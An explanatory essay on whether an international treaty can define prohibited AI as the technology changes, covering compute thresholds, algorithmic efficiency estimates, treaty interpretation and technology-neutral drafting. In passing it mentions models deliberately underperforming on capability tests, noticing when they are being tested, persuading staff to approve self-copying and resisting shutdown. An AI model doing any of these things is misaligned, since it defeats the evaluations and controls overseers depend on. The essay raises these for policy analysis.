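# Can a treaty define prohibited AI when the technology keeps changing?

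## How a treaty definition can go out of date

States that want to prohibit something by treaty have to define it. Governments need the definition to know what they have agreed to give up, and inspectors need it to know what to look for in a data centre or a company's records. Both tasks are awkward for AI because companies change how they build AI systems from one year to the next, while governments may need years to agree on a text and more years to amend it. It is an open question whether every fixed definition of prohibited AI must therefore go out of date, and whether the problem is permanent or temporary.

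*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI site, reports that more than 200 prominent people and more than 50 organisations launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a joint appeal to governments, on 22 September 2025. A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that an agreement would forbid outright. The signatories asked for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, and left governments to decide what those lines should be. About five weeks before that deadline, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still calling on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

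### Training, inference and the counting of compute

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are very large sets of numbers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers train a network by running it on huge quantities of examples, while software adjusts the numbers after each error. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides training into pre-training, which takes weeks or months and gives the model its broad knowledge, and post-training, which refines it for particular tasks. Inference is the use of the trained model.

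Engineers measure AI training by counting floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each one is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimal points, and the total for a whole run is its training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion of these operations a second. At full speed, one chip performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week (604,800 seconds). Completing a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a week would therefore take about 5,300 of these chips, or twice as many if they ran at half speed.

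The amount of compute used to train a model is a weaker guide to its abilities than it once was. Distillation is the training of a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who used as few as 1,000 examples from leading models to produce highly capable ones. Distillation requires an existing teacher, so it spreads ability without advancing the frontier. Inference scaling means using more compute each time someone runs a model, for instance by having it write out long chains of intermediate steps before it answers. The training total doesn't include this extra compute.

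### Ways to define prohibited AI

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, advised lawmakers to avoid using the term "AI" to define a law's scope and to describe the source of the risk instead: how a system is made, what people use it for, or what it can do. Regulators and treaty drafters have added the amount of compute used to make it. The clauses below are invented examples, one for each approach.

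| Defined by | Invented clause | What inspectors would check |
|---|---|---|
| Input | "No Party shall permit the training of an AI model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP." | Chips, running times, electricity use |
| Technique | "No Party shall permit the training of general-purpose neural networks by reinforcement learning." | Code and training records |
| Capability or behaviour | "No Party shall permit the operation of an AI system able to copy itself to another computer without human approval." | Results of tests on the system |
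| Purpose or effect | "No Party shall permit the use of AI to develop biological weapons." | What users do with the system, and why |

(Reinforcement learning is a training method that rewards a model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones.)

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed draft of the input approach. It proposes that states ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It sets the limits in compute because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can find. Heim and Koessler add that a developer can estimate a training run's compute before it begins and that an outsider can check the figure without learning trade secrets.

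Heim and Koessler would use a training compute threshold only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer examination. Training compute correlates with a model's error rate on its training task, which correlates with capability, which correlates with risk. Each correlation is loose, so the link between compute and risk is looser still. Drafters who ban every model above a threshold rely on it more than Heim and Koessler recommend. Scher and colleagues reply, in effect, that nobody knows which scale of training is dangerous and that a limit set too high could be disastrous, so a crude, cautious limit is better than waiting for a good one.

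Campaigners for red lines mostly define prohibited AI by its behaviour and purpose. Schuett recommends that drafters combine approaches, because a clause with several elements covers fewer harmless systems. The drawback in a fast-moving field is that if a system has to meet every element before the ban applies, a developer can escape the ban by changing any one of them.

### What goes wrong as the technology changes

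Drift is the widening gap between what a definition covers and what its drafters meant it to cover. A definition that drifts can miss dangerous systems, cover harmless ones, or depend on something that has become impossible to measure.

A compute threshold can go out of date because algorithmic efficiency, the capability achieved with a given amount of training compute, rises as methods and data improve. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this affects their own limit. By the time an agreement took effect, they write, models trained at 10²⁴ FLOP would be more capable than models trained with that much compute today, "potentially much more". Post-training also raises capability without a matching increase in training compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that it can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, and Bengio and colleagues report that recent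 gains have come increasingly from post-training and from compute at the time of use.

The other approaches also develop gaps as technology changes. A ban on a technique stops working when developers reach the same result by another route, and Schuett considers it highly uncertain whether today's techniques will still be in use. The hypothetical clause on self-copying would miss a system that persuades an employee to approve the copy. A ban on a purpose is less affected by technical change, since a biological weapon is the same weapon whatever software helped to design it. But it covers only the harms its drafters thought of, and Schuett expects new applications will almost certainly emerge.

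A definition can also cover too much. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act defined AI as software built with any technique on an annexed list. *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021) objected that this would turn almost all software into "AI". Schuett thought the worry overdone, because the draft's main duties applied only to a separate list of high-risk uses, which left the definition of AI as an "empty shell". They may both be right. An overly broad definition does little harm when another part of the text limits the duties, but a ban based on the definition alone would have no such limit. The draft's definition was too broad from the start, so it did not, strictly speaking, go out of date.

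A compute threshold can also go out of date because chips get cheaper. Heim and Koessler put the rental cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run at about $7 million, and cite a finding that the compute a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the same run would cost roughly $260,000 ten years later, which a university department could afford. The resulting model would be no safer, but if institutions had meanwhile learned to cope with models of that strength, the ban would fall on many small developers who threaten nobody. The same threshold can therefore need lowering, because efficient methods make small runs dangerous, and raising, because it has come to cover harmless work. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the same point about technology control lists, which can become too loose or too strict as circumstances change.

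A definition can also go out of date when inspectors can no longer measure what it prohibits. This problem gets less attention, but it may be the worst of the three for behavioural terms, because an inspector has to show that a system can or cannot do something. Heim and Koessler note that small changes in wording can greatly change a model's answers, that proving the absence of an ability is hard, and that a developer or a deceptive model could underperform on purpose. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of meetings of AI scientists, says developers should demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross a line, and calls for investment so that testing can keep pace. Developers have the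 most access to their systems, but giving them this responsibility does not produce a test that works.

Compute is easier to measure but has a milder form of the same weakness. Developers have no standard way of counting it. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because fine-tuning, a common part of post-training, usually adds about 1 per cent. A recital to the EU's AI Act would also include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The choice hardly mattered in 2024, but it matters more as developers shift effort into post-training. The unit of measurement can also become outdated. Heim and Koessler advise writing "operations" instead of "floating-point operations" (FLOP), because future chips might use whole-number arithmetic, and a huge training run could then contain very few FLOP.

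### The moving-target claim, strong and weak

People who say that AI is a moving target may be making a strong claim or a weak one. The strong claim is that no fixed definition can last, because any wording describes features of present systems, those features change, and developers have a strong incentive to change them to avoid the ban. The weak claim is that a definition can last if it is updated, but that treaties are hard to keep up to date.

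A fixed definition of AI does not have to go out of date. Schuett examined definitions going back to the 1960s and judged them flexible enough to absorb technical progress. He rejected them because they were vague and covered far too much. Similarly, a ban on "dangerous machine intelligence" would never go out of date, but nobody could inspect for it. It is much harder to dismiss the narrower claim that no fixed definition can be both lasting and precise enough to check. Schuett did rate capability definitions as both precise and flexible, but his examples were abilities such as physically handling objects, which an inspector can watch, unlike deception or power-seeking.

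The weak claim has support from people who favour thresholds. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* recommends reviewing thresholds and lists at least once a year, and Heim and Koessler suggest examining them every couple of months. Those schedules are for a regulator that can change its own rules. An amendment to a treaty normally binds only the states that ratify it, although some treaties put their numbers in annexes that are easier to change. Reaching a first agreement can be even slower. At the UN talks on autonomous weapons, Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy." On 21 November 2026 states extended those long-running talks by two years without committing to binding limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

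### Drift against update time

A treaty's definition of prohibited AI stays useful if the parties can update it faster than changes in the technology make it useless. The update time runs from the discovery that the definition no longer fits to the day a corrected one binds the parties.

For a compute threshold the comparison takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose the drafters set the limit below the level they believe dangerous by a factor *m*, the margin, and suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor *g* each year. The margin is gone after

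*D* = log *m* / log *g* years.

With a tenfold margin and, purely for illustration, a yearly factor of three, *D* is about 2.1 years. The ban keeps working if the parties can correct the number in one year, but if they need five, it has a gap for most of that time. Raising the margin to a hundredfold only doubles *D*, to 4.2 years, and extends the ban to training runs a hundredth of the size that the drafters believe dangerous. Late discovery also uses up part of *D*, and discovery may come very late for behaviours that nobody can measure well.

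Updating a treaty's compute threshold quickly is necessary but may not be enough. If the threshold starts at 10²⁴ FLOP and is cut to a third of its value every year, it reaches 10²⁰ FLOP after a little over eight years. A single A100 chip can perform that much computation in less than four days, so even if every update is made on time, inspectors end up having to monitor anyone who owns one such chip. Heim and Koessler point out, however, that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast a threshold must fall, since defences and institutions improve too.

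Heim and Koessler describe a compute threshold that updates immediately because it is tied to the largest existing model, for example at a tenth of its compute. That works for a duty to report, which should follow the frontier, but it would undermine a ban, because anyone who trained a bigger model in breach of the treaty would raise the limit for everybody else.

### What "temporary" can mean

People who call the difficulty temporary may have quite different things in mind.

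The terms in a treaty may settle as the science matures. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* describes how experts might identify clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then use case studies to narrow the grey area between them until little doubt remains. On that account, "autonomous self-replication" is already fairly close to a technical definition. "Power-seeking" is far from one, since a system that acquires more computing power to finish a harmless task looks much like one that acquires it for worse reasons. If the terms do settle, a treaty will need some early corrections but very few later. However, case studies clear up doubts about systems people have already seen, and the next generation may raise new doubts.

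The agreement itself could also slow the change. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research into better training algorithms as well as the size of training runs. In the formula above, this would move *g* towards one and lengthen *D*, perhaps to decades. The longer *D* would depend on enforcing the research ban, and a few people with an idea are harder to find than thousands of chips. Progress made before the treaty takes effect would still reduce the margin.

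The third sense is much less comforting, because the measurable proxy may work only for a limited period. Heim and Koessler defend training compute as the best filter available "currently", but accept that it could stop tracking risk altogether if developers moved away from deep learning or if pre-training came to matter less. They expect a gradual decline, which would leave time to prepare. Settled terms or slower research would remove the difficulty itself. If the proxy expired, the difficulty would remain without a remedy, so a treaty built on compute would need another definition ready before then.

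## What legal theory says about treaties and technological change

People have complained that law cannot keep up with technology since at least the arrival of the railways. Writers on technology policy call this the pacing problem. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) describes it as the notion that innovation increasingly outruns the ability of laws and regulations to keep up. Legal theorists have tried to explain why this happens, and their explanations are the main support for the strong claim about AI definitions.

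### Why law falls behind

David Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a dilemma of timing. Governments can easily change a technology's course while it is young, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. A definition of prohibited AI written early therefore rests on guesses about which systems are dangerous, while one written late faces opposition from the companies and armed forces that depend on those systems. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, which supports the weak claim better than the strong one.

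Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, studies what happens to existing law when technology changes and sorts the problems into four kinds. A new technology may need a law of its own, make it unclear how an old law applies, make an old rule cover harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct, or make the rule useless. For example, the US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 so that copyright owners would be paid for digital copying, which at the time meant copying to digital tape. Copying then moved to the internet, and the Act stayed in force but did not cover most of it. Crootof uses the title of *Jurisprudential space junk* as a name for treaties that, like dead satellites still in orbit, remain in place after new technology has left them without effect.

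Bennett Moses uses two philosophers' accounts of the "open texture" of language to argue that better drafting can reduce this uncertainty but not eliminate it. H.L.A. Hart pointed out that a word such as "vehicle" clearly covers cars but may or may not cover roller skates. A careful drafter can reduce that doubt by listing what counts. Friedrich Waismann argued that no wording can remove doubt completely, because the world can change in ways that nobody considered. For example, the meaning of "mother" was clear until in vitro fertilisation allowed one woman to supply the egg and another to bear the child. A rule giving custody to "the mother" could then refer to either woman, and a lawmaker in 1800 could not have prevented this by drafting more carefully.

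AI treaties already contain terms that depend on how the technology currently works. A limit on the compute used "in training", for example, assumes that training ends before use begins. If developers built systems that keep learning while people use them, inspectors would have to decide whether that use also counted as training.

### The strong claim in five premises

The narrower form of the strong claim is that no fixed definition is both lasting and checkable. It depends on the first four of these premises. The fifth explains why the lack of such a definition would matter in practice.

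1. *A checkable definition has to describe features of systems known to its drafters.* Bennett Moses supports this. Lawmakers write rules in a particular technological setting, she argues, with assumptions about what is possible.
2. *Drafters cannot foresee which features will stop marking out the dangerous systems.* Collingridge supports this with his account of early ignorance, and Waismann with his account of language.
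3. *Those features and the danger will come apart.* Bennett Moses and Crootof support this, but with cases where it happened, which do not prove that it always will. Bennett Moses herself observes that a car with electric windows is still a vehicle under traffic rules older than electric windows.
4. *Nobody can close the gap by reading the old words in a new way.* None of these writers defends this premise, and Bennett Moses rejects it for national courts, which she wants to interpret laws by their purpose.
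5. *The parties cannot amend the text in time.* The late half of Collingridge's dilemma supports this. So does *Treaty Stasis*, which warns that states may use a small technical fix as an opening to renegotiate everything else. Crootof's image also presupposes it, since parties who could easily repair a dead treaty would not leave it in orbit.

The premise that a technology's features will stop matching its danger is probably stronger for AI than for most of Bennett Moses's examples. She notes that the inventors of railways and the internet were not trying to get around the law, unlike a tax lawyer looking for a loophole. A compute ban would put AI developers in the tax lawyer's position, because anyone who could reach a forbidden level of ability with 9 × 10²³ FLOP would have a good reason to do so.

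### Later agreement and later practice

The main objection is to the fourth premise. Fairfield makes the general case in *Runaway Technology* ("Law can keep up"), but for treaties the argument depends on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how states make, interpret and end treaties. Under Article 31, interpretation starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The article also gives the parties ways to influence that meaning after they have signed.

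Article 31(3)(a) requires interpreters to take into account any later agreement between the parties about what the treaty means or how it applies. The parties to an AI treaty could, for example, use their regular conferences to agree that "training" includes fine-tuning. An expert interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Updating Cold War-era Outer Space Treaty long overdue, but big hurdles loom* (2026) says such meetings have made progress on environmental treaties by "thickening" existing obligations, without a new treaty.

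Article 31(3)(b) covers what the parties later do in applying the treaty, where this establishes their agreement on how to read it. If every party counted fine-tuning towards the limit for ten years and nobody objected, a court could conclude that they had agreed it counts.

Both routes need the parties to agree and are meant for interpreting a text rather than replacing it, but the line between interpreting and replacing is blurred. The International Court of Justice (2009) accepted that parties can, through their practice, tacitly agree to depart from their original intent. The International Law Commission, the UN body that studies and codifies such rules, was more cautious in 2018, presuming that parties who agree on a reading intend to interpret their treaty, not amend it.

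### Costa Rica v. Nicaragua

Sometimes a word in a treaty can take on a new meaning without any later agreement. The leading case concerned the San Juan River. An 1858 treaty gave the river to Nicaragua and gave Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate part of it "con objetos de comercio". By the 1990s Costa Rican boats were carrying tourists, and Nicaragua was charging the passengers fees. Nicaragua argued that the phrase meant "with articles of trade", and that even if it meant "for the purposes of commerce", commerce in 1858 meant goods and not services.

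The Court rejected the first argument on grammatical grounds, because reading the phrase as "with articles of trade" would make the rest of the sentence meaningless. Its answer to the second argument matters for AI. The Court said that interpreters look for what the parties intended when they made the treaty, but that the parties may have intended a word to have a meaning that could evolve. If they used a generic term, knowing that its meaning was likely to change, and made the treaty for a very long or unlimited period, a court should generally presume that they intended this. "Comercio" is a generic term for a class of activity and the treaty was perpetual, so the word's present meaning applied. The Court did not need to decide whether that meaning had changed since 1858.

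The Court rejected Costa Rica's broader claim that commerce included all contact between people, even visits by officials bringing health services to villages on the bank. On that reading, the words "for the purposes of commerce" would have excluded almost nothing. The Court made payment the test, so carrying passengers for a real price is commerce but running a public service is not.

According to *Case Concerning the Dispute Regarding Navigational and Related Rights* (2011), lawyers had associated this technique mainly with human rights treaties, so its use in a dispute about river traffic was significant. But the technique does not apply to every old word. The Court cited an earlier case in which it had kept to the 1890 meaning of "thalweg" (the line of a river's main channel) when fixing the border between Botswana and Namibia.

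### "Artificial intelligence" and "10²⁴ FLOP"

Suppose a treaty of unlimited duration forbids states to build "artificial intelligence able to prevent humans from shutting it down", but doesn't define "artificial intelligence". Years later, a laboratory builds such a system without a neural network. There is a strong case that the treaty covers it, because "artificial intelligence" names a class of things, as "comercio" names a class of activities, and no negotiator today could claim to have expected that class to stay the same. The presumption that the term's meaning evolves would be weaker if the treaty ran for only five years or defined AI by a list of current techniques. The present meaning governs even when it is narrower, so if people stopped calling some kind of software "artificial intelligence", a developer could argue that the treaty no longer covered that software.

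Suppose the treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. In 2027, a run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP produces a model that everyone considers dangerous. In 2030, a better method produces an equally capable model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The later run is legal under any theory of interpretation. "10²⁴" still means what it meant in 2027, but a given amount of compute now produces a more capable model. The Court's presumption does not apply either, because a number is not a generic term and negotiators who choose one normally do so to fix the limit.

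A court has slightly more freedom to interpret the words around the number than the number itself. It might accept that "training" had come to include post-training, or that "FLOP" included whole-number arithmetic on newer chips. Either reading could put a run that had fallen just short of the limit over it, but would not lower the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³.

So the reply defeats the fourth premise for generic words but not for numbers, the terms that inspectors can check most easily.

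### Consent and fair notice

Even when a treaty uses generic words, a state may object that it never agreed to their new meaning. The Court reasons that an evolving meaning respects consent because the parties chose a word that could evolve. But this is a presumption about what the parties intended, and a state can block it by insisting on a closed definition when the treaty is drafted. A state can also refuse to accept the new reading. Lawfare attributes the collapse of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a 1987 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, to disputes over newer technologies, including missiles and unmanned aircraft.

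A court can settle such a dispute only if it has jurisdiction, and even then it works slowly. In 2001 Nicaragua announced that it would no longer accept the Court's authority over treaties as old as the one on the San Juan, then agreed to suspend that decision for three years. Costa Rica filed its case in 2005, and the judgment came in July 2009, eleven years after the two countries' disagreements of July 1998. Such a delay may be tolerable for a river treaty, but a compute limit could lose its whole safety margin long before a court ruled.

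Fair notice is a separate difficulty. A treaty binds states, so national law has to bind the developers who decide whether to stop or continue a training run. Human rights law forbids convicting someone for an act that was not an offence at the time, and criminal courts generally resolve doubtful wording in favour of the accused. A prosecutor therefore could not rely on a meaning of "artificial intelligence" that emerged after the training run. Governments can avoid much of this problem by publishing each new interpretation and applying it only from that date. Models trained before then would still exist, though, so the treaty would need to ban operating dangerous systems as well as training them.

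### Rules, standards and neutral wording

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. A rule settles in advance what people may do ("no driving above 100 km/h"), while a standard leaves the judgement to whoever applies it later ("no driving at an unreasonable speed"). Louis Kaplow, an American law professor, argued in 1992 that rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so rules suit conduct that happens often. Very large training runs are rare, so his reasoning favours a standard. But inspectors need to know what to look for before a run finishes, and a state that suspects its rival will not want to argue about what is reasonable, so a treaty may still need a rule.

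Technology-neutral drafting aims for the durability of a standard without giving up too much of the clarity of a rule. Bennett Moses uses the example of car brakes. A law could require a particular braking technology or, more neutrally, require a car to stop within a set distance on a wet road. The neutral version treats all existing brakes fairly, but it would ban a future car that stopped slowly and bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit. Lawmakers can state their aim more and more generally until they reach "All must act so as to preserve human life", which new inventions can't make obsolete but which is too vague for car makers to use. For AI, the same progression might run from banning a training method to limiting compute, then to banning an ability, and finally to imposing a duty not to endanger humanity.

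She advises making the law as general as it can be while still working, and letting an expert agency write and revise the details. National governments have such agencies, but treaties often do not, and states may be reluctant to give one that power. Neutral wording can also be harder to agree on. She notes that when lawmakers have different aims, a narrow clause about one technology may be the only compromise available. For example, two governments that disagree about what makes AI dangerous might still agree on a numerical limit.

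*Convergent Flexibility* (Canfil 2026) provides some experimental evidence on how much general wording helps a treaty last. It distinguishes vague terms from general ones, which lawyers tend to conflate. A vague term, such as "dangerous", has unclear boundaries, while a general term, such as "vehicle" rather than "horse-drawn carriage", covers a broad category and may still be quite clear. Canfil recruited 450 people with legal training, mostly through national security law societies at American law schools, for a writing contest with about $25,000 in prizes. Each wrote advice on whether an imaginary treaty restricted a new satellite. The satellite and the treaty's wording varied between participants. The satellite was either an ordinary improvement or one that followed a kind of orbit the treaty's drafters had not considered. The treaty used either specific terms, such as "planetary barycenter"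 (the centre of mass around which a planet and its satellites move), or broader ones, such as "gravitational centerpoint".

Participants readily applied the specific text to the ordinary satellite, but mostly did not apply it to the novel one. Canfil estimates the effect at nearly five points on a seven-point scale. Participants given the general text tended to restrict both satellites. Canfil also told some participants that their client was a government that badly wanted the satellite. This made no significant difference to their conclusions, although they argued more from the government's reputation and less from the plain meaning of the words.

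These results count against the simple rule that more precise treaties are stronger, and they suggest that lawyers would stretch "AI system" further than "neural network". They are weaker evidence about what governments would do, because each participant wrote only one brief, with no opposing lawyer and no military advantage at stake, and a government can ignore good advice. General wording also leaves the problem of scope unsolved. A ban on "AI systems" would need some other element to narrow it, as the general-purpose criterion in chemical weapons law does by exempting permitted purposes.

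### When circumstances change completely

A state bound by an obsolete AI ban might invoke Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which covers fundamental changes of circumstances. The article allows a party to withdraw from a treaty, or to end or suspend it, only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. A state cannot invoke the article if its own breach caused the change.

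The International Court of Justice applied these conditions in 1997, when Hungary tried to escape a 1977 treaty that committed it and Czechoslovakia to building dams on the Danube. Hungary's arguments included political upheaval and advances in environmental knowledge. The Court did not accept that the new knowledge had been completely unforeseen, and said that courts must reserve the plea for exceptional cases to keep treaties stable.

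An AI treaty would be a poor candidate for a plea of fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The change must be unforeseen, and it must radically transform the state's remaining obligations. Negotiators of an AI treaty would know that the technology was changing fast, and would very likely say so in the preamble. If better methods made small training runs dangerous, the duty not to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP would become less useful but no harder to meet. A government would have a somewhat better argument if cheap chips obliged it to police thousands of small laboratories, but people have predicted cheaper chips for decades. A successful plea would release the state from the ban, and Article 62 gives no court the power to set a new limit.

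## How fast a compute threshold loses its meaning

A court cannot read "10²⁴" as "10²³", so a compute threshold in a treaty stays the same until the parties agree on a new number. Meanwhile, researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. The faster this happens, the sooner the parties need to update the threshold, but published estimates of the speed differ by a factor of about twenty.

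### The arithmetic of an unchanged cap

If *g* is again the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year, a capability that takes *C* FLOP today takes *C*/*g* in a year's time and *C*/*g*ᵗ after *t* years. To keep covering it, the parties have to lower a threshold *T* at the same pace, so that after *t* years it stands at

*T* / *g*ᵗ.

If the threshold stays at *T* while the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a developer who stays just within the threshold can build a model that would originally have taken *T* × *g*ᵗ of compute.

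If a treaty caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and training efficiency triples every year, then after one year a legal run can produce a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the cap was set. The equivalent rises to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP after two years and 2.7 × 10²⁵ after three, which is above the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. The table adds two faster rates and shows how long a tenfold safety margin would last at each.

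| Yearly factor *g* | Compute needed halves every | Cap needed after three years | What an unchanged cap allows after three years | Tenfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 months | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | what first took 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.1 years |
| 6 | 4.6 months | 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | what first took 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.3 years |
| 60 | 2.0 months | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | what first took 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 0.6 years |

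If the compute needed to match a given model falls sixtyfold a year, a cap that kept pace would drop within three years to what one A100 chip can do in about four hours. The other figure in that row, 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, is harder to believe. A run that size would cost about $150 billion at the price Heim and Koessler use, $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP. The rate was measured by watching developers match existing models, so it is a poor guide to how soon they could match one that nobody has built. The same rate is more plausible over a single year, and it would still use up a tenfold margin in under seven months.

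### Estimates of the yearly factor

The best-known historical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected more than 200 test results, from language models published between 2012 and 2023, that measured how well each model predicted the next word in a standard body of text. They fitted a formula relating that accuracy to the model's size, the amount of training data and the year. The compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly five to fourteen months. That makes *g* about 2.8, with an interval of roughly 1.8 to 5.3. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, cites research that puts the halving time at nine months, or a factor of 2.5 a year.

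Predicting the next word is some distance from the abilities that worry governments. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability more directly. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, and most benchmarks become too easy for new models within months or years, which makes long-run comparison difficult. The researchers therefore put models and benchmarks on one scale, using the equation

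score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)).

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α reflects how much the difficulty varies between questions, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The equation was fitted to 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks from 179 models, each scored on at least four of them. The most capable models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

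That trend does not give *g* directly, because developers were also using several times more compute each year. Isolating efficiency requires comparing models of similar capability released at different times. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a small model released in July 2024, scores 1.66 on the scale, slightly above the 1.60 of the original GPT-4 of March 2023. If the small model took a tenth of the compute, *g* would be about 5.6. OpenAI has not published compute figures for either model, so researchers have to use outside estimates, which makes any value of *g* uncertain. Ho and colleagues describe their efficiency estimates as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

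MIRI's Technical Governance Team, the group behind the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, reached a much higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025). For each level of capability, the team took the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. A weighted average of the slopes gives a factor of about 60 a year, while the median slope gives 16. The team presents this as a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes.

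Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers measured different things. The 2024 estimate mostly covers pre-training, over a decade when companies did little else to their models. The MIRI estimate includes post-training and covers the two years when developers learned to train models to reason at length before answering. Its method also selects models with record-low compute, which probably pushes the result up. Most compute figures are guesses, so as the number of models grows, it becomes more likely that one will appear to set a record because its compute was underestimated.

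A single value of *g* may not suit every danger, either. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models scored higher on a coding benchmark, and lower on one involving images, than their overall capability predicted. The compute needed for a model to help someone design a pathogen could likewise fall faster or slower than the compute needed for a good average score.

### Catching up and the frontier

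Catching up, which means matching an existing model with less compute, is easier than advancing the frontier, which means building a model more capable than any that exists. A developer who is catching up knows that the goal is reachable, can often read how others reached it, and may be able to train on the leading model's answers. The MIRI figure is explicitly a rate of catching up, so using it to predict how quickly the world's best model will improve at a fixed level of compute would probably give a far too high estimate.

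Distillation could explain part of the gap. A student model's training total leaves out the compute used to train its teacher, so the student looks more efficient than it is. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate that distillation and similar methods can reduce training compute by up to about tenfold. If that reduction happens only once, excluding it would cut a sixtyfold gain over one year to sixfold. Over two years, a sixtyfold annual gain compounds to 3,600-fold, and excluding the same tenfold reduction leaves 360-fold, or about nineteenfold a year. Distillation may therefore inflate the catch-up figure a good deal without explaining all of it. The reduction could also recur, because each year's students have better teachers.

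A treaty's inspectors have little reason to care whether a developer achieves a dangerous capability below the compute cap through better methods or by training on the outputs of an existing "teacher" model. But a ban would change the supply of teachers. Nobody could lawfully train a new one above the cap, though those that people had already downloaded would stay in circulation. Developers would then probably keep catching up with pre-treaty models quickly for some years, while progress past them would be slower.

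### Fine-tuning and reasoning training

A 2025 post by Epoch AI, a research institute, and staff at Google DeepMind argues that lowering the compute threshold from time to time is probably not enough. According to the post, this would work if better pre-training methods were the only change, but developers now also improve their models in ways that barely show up in total training FLOP. The treaty could capture some of these improvements by counting compute differently.

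Fine-tuning is the simplest case. A developer could pre-train a model to just below the limit and call the rest of the training fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute. They want to catch disguised training without burdening the many people who make small adjustments to existing models. In December 2024, one public website hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama.

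The 15 per cent figure is derived from published experiments in which a model's error was inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.15. Repeated runs varied by about 1 per cent, so an improvement has to reach about 2 per cent to be confidently distinguished from chance. An improvement of that size takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, an increase of 14.4 per cent, which is rounded up to 15. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer who trained a model up to the cap and then fine-tuned it with just under 15 per cent more compute could reach a true total of about 1.15 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an excess that a treaty could tolerate.

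Fine-tuning can add much more capability than pre-training does with the same number of FLOP. Epoch AI's post compares GPT-4o with o1-high, a model that OpenAI probably made from it by reasoning training. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose from 48 to 77 per cent. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the original compute, although part of the gain came from longer reasoning at the time of use. Under a 15 per cent rule, this training would not count. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about a fifth as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training its base model, and the score on a mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 per cent. That run would count under the rule, but it would raise the official total by only a fifth.

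The rule therefore stops developers from hiding FLOP but does very little about each FLOP yielding more capability. To account for that, drafters would have to weight each kind of training separately, and according to Epoch AI, how the various methods affect capability is still poorly understood. Heim and Koessler, who would not count fine-tuning, would instead lower the threshold to allow for it, with a safety buffer of perhaps a factor of ten. This is cruder but easier to write into a treaty. However, improvements in pre-training would also shrink this buffer, even if post-training did not improve.
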